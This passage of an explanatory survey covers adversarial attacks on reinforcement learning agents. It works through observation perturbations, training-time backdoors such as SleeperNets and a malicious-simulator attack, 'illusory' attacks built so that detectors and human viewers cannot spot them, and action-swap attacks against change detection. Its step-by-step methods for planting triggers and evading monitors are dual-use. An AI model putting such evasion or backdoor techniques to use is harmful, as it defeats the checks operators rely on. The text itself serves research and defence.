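Many attacks aim instead for the largest change in the agent's action probabilities at each step, which is easier to compute. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid to show why this can fall short. One cell gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and either ends the episode. The best and worst routes both pass through one cell and leave it to the right. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to move right there, and so less likely to reach the −1. The attacker would do better not to interfere at that cell.

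Their own attack has two stages. First, the attacker trains an agent of its own in the same environment with the reward reversed, which yields a "deceptive policy" $\pi^-$ that does as badly as possible. Then, at every step, it looks for a small change $\delta$ to the victim's observation that makes the victim act like the deceptive policy:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\,\big\|\,\pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

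$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. All the planning happens in the first stage, so the second is no harder than fooling a classifier into giving a particular label. For the second stage, Qiaoben and colleagues mostly used projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps (ten in their tests) where FGSM takes one. The first stage took fairly little training. For the Atari games, they trained each deceptive policy for 1 million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims.

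The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for four simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues published the learned attack in 2021.

| Robot | No attack | Best step-by-step attack | Learned attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 413 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 1,833 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 339 | −658 | −315 |

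The learned attack did better on HalfCheetah. One possible reason is that the deceptive policy is the worst behaviour for an agent under the attacker's complete control, whereas a real attacker can only induce the actions its budget allows. For example, leading a robot to the top of a staircase achieves little if no false image within the budget will make it take the last step. The learned attack trains against the actual victim under the same budget, so it can avoid such plans.

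On Atari, the two-stage attack cut a DQN agent's BeamRider score from 2,252 to 7, while the best rival attack cut it to 134. In Space Invaders, the DQN agent scored zero in all five episodes under the two-stage attack. The attack had a smaller advantage against agents trained with PPO, another common method. In Space Invaders, these agents scored 166 under the two-stage attack and 172 under its best rival, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

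Chance does limited harm to this kind of attacker, because only the average loss matters. A parcel robot sent over the slippery tiles still reaches the office on most runs, but its average loss is the same 3.25 per delivery.

### A chosen policy

Making an agent imitate another policy can also be an end in itself. The attacker picks a policy $\pi^\dagger$ and tries to minimise the average difference between it and the victim's behaviour under attack, $\pi_\xi$:

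$$\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_\xi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

A natural measure of success is the share of states in which the agent does what the attacker's chosen policy would do. That policy doesn't have to be a bad one. When the tiles have a 5% slip rate, a robot that an attacker steers onto the carpet every time loses only 0.37 per delivery, or about 5%. An attacker with access to training can make the change permanent by altering the rewards.

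This aim is fairly resistant to chance because the chosen policy specifies what to do wherever a slip takes the robot. An agent that follows that policy in 95% of the states it visits scores 95% on the test, whichever states those are.

### Arrival at a chosen state

Lin and colleagues set out to lure an agent into a chosen state $s_g$ after $H$ steps. Their *enchanting attack* repeats four operations:

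1. A neural network trained on video of the game predicts what the screen will look like after a given sequence of actions.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and draws new sequences that resemble those. After several rounds, it takes the best sequence as its plan.
3. It alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the plan.
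4. It observes the actual result and makes a new plan from there.

The attacker needs information about the victim only for the third operation, which finds the false image that will produce the desired action, and not for the prediction model.

To choose targets without bias, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting screen. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. They counted it as successful if the distance between the final screen and the recorded one, scaled by the image resolution, was at most 1. They tested ten starting points per game and values of $H$ from 1 to 120.

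For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert, against both DQN and A3C agents. It succeeded less often in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues attribute this to both games having several enemies that move randomly, which made the video predictions less accurate.

The enemies' random movements may have caused a second problem. The success test compares whole screens, including the enemies. Unless restoring the saved game also restored its random numbers, the enemies could have moved differently the second time, and an attacker who reproduced every action might still have missed the target. A test that compared only the position of the agent's own submarine or helicopter would be easier to pass and closer to what most attackers would care about.

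Chance makes this aim hard to achieve because every step of the plan has to go as intended. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which goes as intended with probability 0.95, and the attacker doesn't re-plan. The whole plan succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An attacker who only wanted to take one unit of return at each step would get 9.5 units out of 10 on average. A 40-step plan would succeed only 13% of the time, and raising that to 70% would require each step to work with probability 0.991.

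Re-planning can recover much of this if mistakes are reversible. If a failed step leaves the agent where it was and the attacker has 12 attempts to complete the ten steps, the chance of success rises from 60% to 98%. But if a failed step sends the agent through a door that locks behind it, re-planning doesn't help.

An attacker can steer an agent somewhere without reducing its return much. A thief might want the parcel robot to pass through a side room, where he can copy the address label. If the detour adds one move to the carpet route, the robot still delivers the parcel, and the delay lowers the return by 10% with a discount factor of 0.9, or by 1% with a discount factor of 0.99. The thief achieves his goal, but the attack would be rated weak if judged by how much it lowers the return.

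### A chosen action when a trigger appears

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off later with a signal, called the trigger. The attacker wants the agent to take a target action $a^+$ whenever it sees the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. For an agent with a limited list of actions, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, express the two aims as

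$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \min\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\big|\Big],$$

where $\delta(s)$ is now the state $s$ with the trigger added, $\pi^+$ is the policy with the backdoor, $\pi$ is a clean one, and both values come from the untampered environment. Their attack alters a small share of the observations and rewards recorded in training. It achieved a success rate of 100% in six environments, including a driving task and a Bitcoin trading task, while the agents earned at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return on average.

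The agent's obedience to the attacker is therefore a separate quantity from the damage the attack causes. Suppose a yellow sticker on the wall sends the parcel robot over the tiles. If the sticker appears on one delivery in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.03 per delivery, less than half a percent. Nobody would notice a loss this small in the robot's records, yet the attacker can choose exactly which parcel to endanger.

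SleeperNets requires access to the computer on which the agent trains. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, study an attacker who only supplies the simulator, as an outside developer might. Such an attacker can alter what happens in the simulation, but the victim computes the rewards elsewhere, so the attacker can neither change them nor see them. The attack, called Daze, works as follows:

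1. The simulator runs normally but occasionally adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again, so obeying has no bad consequences.
3. If the agent responds with anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for a while and executes random actions instead. The further the agent's action was from the target, the longer this lasts.

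Suppose the target action is "take the tiles" and the trigger appears in the mail room. If the robot obeys, it loses one time step and then takes the carpet, for a value of $0.9 \times 7.29 = 6.56$. If it disobeys and the simulator picks its route at random, the value is the average of 7.29 and 4.04, which is 5.67. The robot therefore learns to obey, even though nobody has changed its rewards. After deployment, no malicious simulator cancels the command, so the robot drives onto the tiles when it sees the trigger.

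Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's target action when the trigger appears, and is also the best policy in the original environment. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal, which seems reasonable for almost any task worth training an agent on. The table gives their results for tasks with continuous actions, where an action counts as a match if every component is within 0.2 of the target.

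| Task (simulated) | Obeys the trigger | Return without trigger | Return of clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

The trigger appeared in 1% of time steps in the first three tasks. In Hopper, the simulator had to take over in only another 0.3% of steps. On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3% of steps, agents obeyed it between 97.6% and 99.9% of the time. SleeperNets, adapted to continuous actions, reached at most 7.5% in the first three tasks. Rathbun and colleagues adapted it themselves, and a better adaptation might narrow the gap.

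The reported normal return did not drop on the first three tasks. It fell 6% on HalfCheetah, though it varies by about that much between training runs. It fell 11% for the Waiter agent, which carries a ball to a table.

They also ran the Intersection and Waiter policies on physical robots. In the filmed examples, the Intersection robot accelerated into another vehicle when the trigger was present, and the Waiter robot swerved and dropped the ball. This shows that a backdoor can still work when a policy is moved from simulation to hardware, but the success rates in the table all come from simulation.

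The choice of target action may have helped Daze reach 92%, so the result may not hold for other actions. In the first three tasks, the target was always the most extreme negative value for every motor. *TrojanTO* (2025), a study of backdoors in agents that learn from recorded data, reports that success rates depend strongly on which action the attacker picks, and recommends testing several kinds.

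Randomness in the environment has little chance to disrupt the link between trigger and action, because both occur within one time step. It can still affect the outcome, since accelerating into a junction causes a crash only if something is in the way. Triggers can also span several steps. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a 3-by-3-pixel patch, from sequential ones, such as a pattern of actions over four consecutive steps. If each part of a four-step trigger comes through correctly with probability 0.95, the whole trigger does so only 81% of the time.

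Outside a simulator, the attacker also has to cope with sensors it can't influence. A printed pattern changes a robot's camera image but not its other sensor readings, and the agent's decision may depend on all of them together. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) identifies this as a neglected problem and describes an attack that learns a varied set of printable triggers instead of a single fixed one. The attack consistently outperformed earlier backdoor attacks on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

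### Slower learning

An attacker might be content to delay an agent. Its objective is then the regret that builds up over $K$ training episodes,

$$\max\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy the agent uses in episode $k$. A simpler test is to count how many episodes the agent needs before it reaches a given return.

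Randomness helps this attacker. With a 20% slip rate, the parcel robot's return on the tiles varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the robot needs about 44 trips over the tiles to estimate their value with a standard error of 1. If an attacker adds zero-mean random noise with the same standard deviation to the reported returns, the robot needs about 88 trips. It loses an average of 3.25 on each extra trip, or about 143 in total.

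The robot still learns in the end that the carpet is the right choice, and takes it. Testing the trained agent would reveal no fault, and an attacker who wanted the lowest return after training would have achieved nothing. A more ambitious attacker could try to keep the robot from ever learning about the tiles.

### The attacker's own profit

In the most general case, $R_\xi$ is whatever benefits the attacker. If the attacker gains exactly what the agent loses, the aim is again to give the agent the lowest return, but their interests need not be opposed. At a slip rate of about 6.4%, the parcel robot's two routes have the same expected return. A contractor who is paid for every robot that crosses the carpet could divert all the deliveries that way without lowering the robot's expected return. Anyone who judged the attack by the agent's return would conclude that it had failed, or that there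 had been no attack.

Such an attack may also be easier to carry out. An agent that has learned accurate values will rate two equally good routes almost the same, so a small perturbation can be enough to change its choice. An attacker trying to minimize the agent's return often has to overcome a strong preference for better actions.

Experiments rarely measure how much an attacker could profit from manipulating an agent. The SleeperNets tests on Bitcoin trading, for instance, recorded whether the agent took the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appeared and how much the agent earned, but not how much someone could have made by trading against it.

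How much chance matters to an attacker depends on whether the gain builds up over many events or rests on one. The contractor collects a fee per crossing and loses little if a few robots go the other way. A thief who needs the robot at a certain door at a certain minute may get nothing if a single step goes wrong, which is the same problem Lin and colleagues' attacker faces.

### Adding cost and stealth

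Any of these objectives can come with a price for interfering and a limit on the risk of discovery:

$$\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R_\xi(\tau) - \lambda\, C(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{detection}) \le \alpha$$

$C$ measures how much the attacker interferes, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of interference, and $\alpha$ is the highest risk of detection the attacker will accept. Haroon and colleagues' jamming attacker had this kind of objective.

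When each act of interference counts against the attacker, chance becomes a bigger obstacle for attackers who need an exact sequence. In the ten-step example, an attacker who starts again after every failed step must interfere at an average of about 13.4 steps per success, instead of 10. An attacker who wants only to lower the average return interferes at ten steps and does 95% of the damage it would do without chance.

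Stealth has more than one meaning in this literature. The backdoor studies call an attack stealthy if the agent performs as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent. An attacker who wants a low return on every episode can't meet that condition, however small the changes to each image. An attack that does meet it may still be easy to detect. As Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, SleeperNets may need to make very large changes to individual rewards in some environments, and a victim who checks the training data for outliers could spot them even if the agent's performance looks normal.

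## Can randomness in the environment hide an attack?

An attacker can hide an attack in the environment's randomness by showing the agent only observations that normally occur, about as often as they normally occur. Keeping the false observations close to the true ones is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition.

Suppose the tiles on the parcel robot's short route are wet on one morning in three. If an attacker replaces the camera picture on a wet morning with one of dry tiles, thousands of pixels may change, but dry tiles are common enough that the picture gives no sign of an attack. Now suppose the robot drives off the first carpet square, and the attacker alters its position reading to show it still there. This change is small, but the wheels never slip on carpet. If the robot's model includes this fact, it can detect with certainty from one reading that something is wrong.

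Researchers still commonly limit only the size of each change an attacker makes. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, bounds each false observation so that it resembles a sensor error. This stops the attacker from replacing an observation outright, but still allows sequences of readings that no real machine could produce. He et al. also ran two detectors on 1,000 altered states from each attack they compared. They report that their own attack, AAT, evaded both, but the detectors judged each state separately and did not check whether it could have followed from the one before.

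*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a common weakness of observation attacks. In an example from an early version of the paper, an attacker that kept its changes as small as possible lured an agent into a lava cell on a small grid by falsifying a single position reading. The agent had only moved forward, but its readings showed it jumping diagonally.

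### Telling a biased coin from a fair one

Detecting an attack is a problem in hypothesis testing, which means using data to choose between two explanations. Suppose a gambler suspects that a casino has replaced a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time. He could accuse the casino when the coin is fair, which is a false alarm, or type I error, or he could trust the casino when the coin is biased, which is a miss, or type II error. Statisticians write the probabilities of these errors as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, respectively.

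The best test adds up the evidence from each flip. A head is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one, and a tail is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ times as likely. The gambler adds the logarithms of these ratios, +0.18 for each head and −0.22 for each tail, and accuses the casino if the total passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses less often.

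The KL divergence measures how much evidence each flip provides on average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If $P$ is the fair coin and $Q$ the biased one, this comes to 0.0204 per flip. The divergence adds up over independent flips, so 100 flips give 2.04. It also limits what any test can achieve:

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

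For a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%, the left-hand side is 2.77, so the gambler needs at least 136 flips. The best test with a fixed number of flips needs more, about 300.

If the divergence is zero, the inequality holds only when $\alpha = 1 - \beta$. A gambler who raises the alarm over 3% of fair coins will therefore also raise it over 3% of swapped coins, however long he watches.

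### The definition of an illusory attack

Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's experience. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does in a normal episode, and $\rho_\xi$ the distribution when the attacker follows the rule $\xi$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack is the rule that gives the agent the lowest expected return $G$ within a limit on the divergence:

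$$\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\xi}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the agent's experience may depart from normal, not the size of a perturbation. The attacker may choose its false observations at random. It may also base them on everything the agent has seen and done so far, which it needs to do to keep them consistent with one another.

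With $\epsilon = 0$, the result is a *perfect illusory attack*. No test on the agent's observations and actions can detect it, even over many episodes.

A limit above zero hides an attack only temporarily. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 6% of attacked episodes. But the divergence adds up over independent episodes, and after about 280 of them it passes 2.77, the minimum needed to achieve the gambler's error rates.

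A positive limit also permits an occasional observation that would be impossible without the attack. Suppose the casino's new coin lands on its edge in 5% of flips and is otherwise fair. Its divergence from the fair coin is only 0.05 per flip, because the formula averages over the fair coin's outcomes, which never include landing on the edge. But the first edge landing proves that someone has swapped the coin. A small $\epsilon$ makes such exposure unlikely in any one episode without ruling it out.

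### An example with two starting states

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a one-step environment that starts in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common state with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state, picks one of two actions and receives a reward. Its expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 if the attacker always shows it the wrong state, and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack. If a wrong action earns nothing, these returns imply that the right action earns 2 in the rare state and 1/2 in the common state.

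| | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false observation in the rare state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a false observation in the common state | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| How often the agent sees the rare state | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected return | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |

To stay hidden, the attacker has to make the agent see the rare state in exactly a third of episodes. Suppose it misreports the rare state with probability $p$ and the common state with probability $q$. The two kinds of false report cancel out if $p/3 = 2q/3$, so $q$ must be half of $p$. The agent's expected return is then

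$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-p) \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(1-\tfrac{p}{2}\right) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{5}{6}p,$$

which is lowest when $p = 1$. Hiding therefore costs the attacker a sixth of the damage it could otherwise do.

An agent can't detect even the unrestricted attack from a single observation, because both states also occur without an attack. It has to notice that the rare state has become twice as common as it should be. The divergence is 0.23 per episode, so with the gambler's error rates, detection takes at least a dozen episodes.

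An attacker can also choose an intermediate limit. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it could misreport the common state about 73% of the time and reduce the return to 0.09. When Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attackers in this environment, looser limits also led to more damage, and the measured divergence stayed within the limit.

The more unpredictable the starting state is, the more often a perfect illusory attack can misreport it. If the rarer state has probability $r$, the attack can misreport the start of at most a share $2r$ of all episodes, made up of every rare start and an equal number of common ones. That limit is two thirds of episodes in the example, but it would be 2% if the rare state came up once in a hundred episodes.

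### When nothing is random

If the starting state is always the same, $r$ is zero and the attacker can't misreport that state. If each action also has only one possible result, the agent can work out every later state from its own actions. An agent that knows the starting state and the result of each action, and that observes the full state, can predict each observation exactly. A false observation would then never occur in normal experience, so the attacker can keep the divergence at zero only by not attacking.

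The agent does need to know where it starts. In the early lava example, the agent began in the same cell each time, but the attack only had to ensure that every reported move was possible. The attacker misreported the agent's position consistently, so the moves looked normal and the agent walked into the lava. The attacker exploited the agent's ignorance of its starting cell, since an agent that knew it would have noticed the first false reading.

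In another version, the agent started at random in either the top or the bottom cell of the left-hand column. The attacker deceived the agent only when it started at the bottom, because luring it into the lava from the top would have required reporting an impossible move. The agent presumably saw itself start at the top every time. Each episode would look possible on its own, but an agent that kept count would notice that it never seemed to start at the bottom. The definition that Franzmeyer and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 excludes this attack, because it requires observations to be possible and to occur with roughly the right frequencies.

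### Hiding in simulated machines

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on four standard simulations. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Pendulum it holds a pendulum upright. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that have to move forward. The physics is deterministic, and only the starting position is random.

That was enough for a perfect illusory attack, which needs no training:

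1. The possible starting positions are symmetric around a central point. The attacker shows the agent the mirror image of the true start, so a pole that leans slightly to the left appears to lean to the right.
2. The attacker then runs its own simulation from this false start. It feeds the agent's actions into the simulation and shows the agent the results.

The agent sees an ordinary run in which it balances the pole, but the same actions make the real pole fall. The attacker must control the agent's entire observation and have a simulator that matches the real machine.

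The attacker learned $\epsilon$-illusory attacks by trial and error. Franzmeyer and colleagues could not calculate the exact divergence over long episodes, so they instead used a 50-step average of the squared distance between each false observation and the one the simulator predicted from the agent's previous observation and action. Whenever this average exceeded the limit, they increased the penalty for exceeding it. Training took 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for an ordinary learned attack.

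The substitute doesn't check how often each starting position appears, so these attacks may not satisfy the formal definition. An exact calculation quickly becomes difficult because each step depends on everything before it. *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a master's thesis (Jain, 2024), extended the exact formulation to two time steps.

The detector used a model of the environment's normal behaviour to score how unusual each step looked, and raised the alarm when the running total of these scores crossed a threshold. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector raised a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. They compared their attacks with the learned attack by Zhang and colleagues, which limits only the size of perturbations. The table gives the agent's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes in which the detector raised the alarm.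 With observations scaled to a maximum of 1, the size limit, $B$, was 0.2 for the learned and $\epsilon$-illusory attacks and 1 for the perfect illusory attack.

| Task | No attack | Learned attack | $\epsilon$-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
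| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Making the perturbations smaller did little to hide the older attacks. At $B = 0.05$, the detector caught the learned attack in 76% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. A simpler attack of that size on CartPole only lowered the agent's score from 500 to 485, yet the detector caught it 87% of the time. The perfect illusory attack, with a size limit twenty times larger, cut the score to 30, and the detector flagged it no more often than normal play.

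Staying hidden weakened the attack very little on CartPole but a lot on the two robots. On Hopper, the perfect illusory attack lowered the return by only 29%, whereas the learned attack made the return strongly negative.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the damage for how often the detector caught each attack. If a detected attack counts as harmless, the learned attack on Hopper does about 76 points of damage on average instead of 1,720, while the $\epsilon$-illusory attack does about 1,200. On the other three tasks, the learned attack does no damage. This adjustment favors the defender because it assumes that the attack is detected early enough to prevent damage, but under the learned attack on CartPole, the pole falls after about nine steps.

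The 0% for HalfCheetah is odd because an undetectable attack should set off the alarm as often as normal play does, as the perfect attacks did. The attacker had trained to match the simulator's predictions, so its false observations may have looked unusually predictable. If so, a detector that also flagged overly predictable episodes might catch it.

The agent in these tests had no access to its reward after training. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify this by pointing out that rewards often arrive late or rarely, so an agent may suffer serious damage before it learns anything from them. But the attack is undetectable only to someone who relies on the observations the attacker controls. Someone standing next to a real HalfCheetah would see that it was no longer running.

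An attacker who controls only part of the observation may be detectable because that part no longer matches the rest. In another early experiment, an agent used two coloured landmarks to find its goal, and the attacker could shift only the landmarks. The attacker learned to move both in the same direction, which led the agent to the wrong cell. But the landmarks then appeared at the wrong distance from the walls. An agent that checked this distance could have detected the attack and navigated by the walls instead.

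### Can people spot the difference?

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to look for attacks. Each student watched a video of the normal system, then 18 clips of Pendulum and 24 of CartPole, shuffled within each task. After each clip, they said whether it showed the same system as the first video.

The students judged 81% of clips under the learned attack suspicious, and 83% of those under the simpler CartPole attack. They judged 32% of clips under $\epsilon$-illusory attacks suspicious, almost the same as the 34% for clips without an attack. The difference from normal clips was statistically significant only for the two older attacks.

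The study gives reasonable evidence that the older attacks look wrong to people, but much weaker evidence that people can't tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour. The standard deviations on the 32% and 34% figures are about 11 percentage points each, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points. The students also had little information to judge by, since the CartPole clips were only ten frames long and each student saw only one introduction to the system. An engineer who works with a machine every day might do better.

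### Attackers with an imperfect copy

Illusory attacks depend on how well the attacker knows the environment's dynamics. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attackers the simulator, which real attackers rarely have.

An attacker without a model could record readings while a machine is working normally and play them back during the attack. But a recording does not respond to the agent's actions, so the agent can test for one by adding small secret variations to its commands and checking whether the readings reflect them. This check fails if the attacker can intercept the commands and simulate their effects, as in a perfect illusory attack.

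Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who builds a copy of the environment by watching it. The attacker then takes control of the real system and shows the agent observations from the copy. The agent has no model of the environment and knows only its estimated Q-values. After each step, it computes how far the outcome fell short of what it expected:

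$$d = \hat{Q}(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat{V}(s')$$

Here $\hat{V}(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the next state's value. The agent averages $d$ separately for each state and action, which removes the effect of chance. It raises the alarm if any average exceeds $(1+\gamma)\bar{e}$ in absolute value, where $\bar{e}$ is an upper limit on the error in its Q-values.

Suppose the parcel robot's tiles have a slip rate of 5%, but the attacker's copy uses 10%. On the middle tile, the robot expects an average reward of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 5 = 9.25$. In the copy, the average is 8.5, so a robot with accurate Q-values would find an average shortfall of 0.75. But the randomness of the tiles makes this shortfall harder to detect, because each crossing ends in either +10 or −5, and it would take about 500 crossings to measure the average with a standard error of 0.2.

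Rani and Franceschetti prove that the method catches the attack without false alarms, given enough data, if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar{e},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest discrepancy in expected return that the attacker's errors cause in any state and action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a discrepancy of 0.75, the robot would need to know its Q-values to within about 0.2.

This condition can be too strict, because it uses the smallest discrepancy while the alarm responds to the largest. The robot never slips on carpet, so an attacker who has watched it cross the carpet once can copy that route exactly. $\Phi_{\min}$ is then zero for the whole environment, and the theorem offers no guarantee, even though the alarm could still go off when the robot crosses the tiles.

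An attacker who watches for longer makes a better copy, and Rani and Franceschetti show that the agent's training time must grow in proportion to the time the attacker spends watching. Attacking only some of the time also makes detection harder. If the attacker is active a tenth of the time, the average discrepancy is a tenth as large, so the agent needs Q-values ten times as accurate. That takes roughly a hundred times as much training, because errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

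Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a random walk with 11 positions and three actions. When the agent had trained on 5,000 steps and the attacker on 1,000, the largest average rose above the alarm threshold during an attack and stayed below it when there was none. In further tests, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, the amount of training the agent needed was proportional to the attacker's, as the theory predicts.

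The discount factor $\gamma$ in these tests was only 0.4, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly counted. In Rani and Franceschetti's formula, the training the agent needs is proportional to $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$ and 3,610 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that plans further ahead could therefore need about 400 times as much training to detect the same attacker.

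## When does randomness help the attacker, and when does it get in the way?

An attacker who replaces an agent's actions can hope that the results will be mistaken for bad luck, which is more likely where bad luck is common. But if chance decides most of what happens, each replacement has little effect. In the wait-or-attack example, chance also limited the damage, but by preventing the attacker from foreseeing the critical state.

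*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who sees the state $s$ and the agent's chosen action $a$, then sends the environment another action $\bar{a}$ in its place. The agent sees the next state but not the replacement action. The agent's policy is fixed, so the attacker again has an MDP to solve, this time with pairs $(s,a)$ as states.

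### How much a swapped action can cost

Russo and Proutiere assume that the reward depends on the state and on the action the agent chose, even if the environment carried out a different one. The attacker can then do harm only by changing which states come next. They prove that the loss in value from any state is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \; \max_{s,a,\bar{a}} \big\| P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,\bar{a}) \big\|_{TV},$$

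where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size. The last term is the total variation distance, the most by which two distributions can disagree about the probability of any event. It is 0 if both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 1 if they have no next state in common.

The proof bounds the loss one step at a time. Each state's value has magnitude at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so one replacement can cause a loss of at most $2\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance. The attacker may make another replacement at every later step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

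Suppose a floor is so icy that a robot ends up on the left 51% of the time when it steers left and 49% of the time when it steers right. The distance between these two outcome distributions is 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, an attacker who swaps the commands can reduce the robot's total discounted reward by at most 3.6, where the largest conceivable loss is 20. At 55% and 45%, the bound rises to 18, which is close to that maximum. For the parcel robot's choice between tiles and carpet, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. The result is therefore informative only when the outcome depends almost entirely on chance.

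The agent's policy does not appear in the bound. Russo and Proutiere take this as a hint that the loss depends mostly on the environment. If so, a robust policy may not exist, and detection may be the better defence. But the policy could still matter, because the bound only covers the worst case. A robot that stays well away from a staircase will surely lose less from swapped commands than one that drives along the top step.

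The assumption about rewards matters more. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the reward depend on the action the environment carries out, while the controller sees only the states and learns its average reward at the end. In one example, two actions lead to the same two states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but one earns 5 and the other 4. An attacker who swaps the first for the second lowers the reward by 1 per step, and the controller cannot detect the swap from the states, however many it observes. The distance between the two actions is zero, so the earlier bound would wrongly imply that the attack was harmless.

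The attacker can also replace an action with a random mix of others. Suppose three actions lead to state A with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and otherwise to state B. If the attacker replaces the second action with a fair coin toss between the other two, the chance of reaching each state stays at 0.5. This depends on randomness in the environment. If the second action always led to one state, no mix of actions that lead elsewhere could reproduce its effect.

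### Detecting a change as quickly as possible

Most swaps do leave traces, so the attacker wants to know how long it has before the agent notices. The agent doesn't know when an attack might start, so it has to decide at every step whether one already has. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The detector should minimise the average delay between the start of the attack and the alarm, for the least favourable starting time, while keeping false alarms at least $\bar{T}$ steps apart on average. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this worst-case problem, in 1971.

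The standard solution is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence:

$$c_t = \max(0,\; c_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad z_t = \ln \frac{P^{\phi}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}$$

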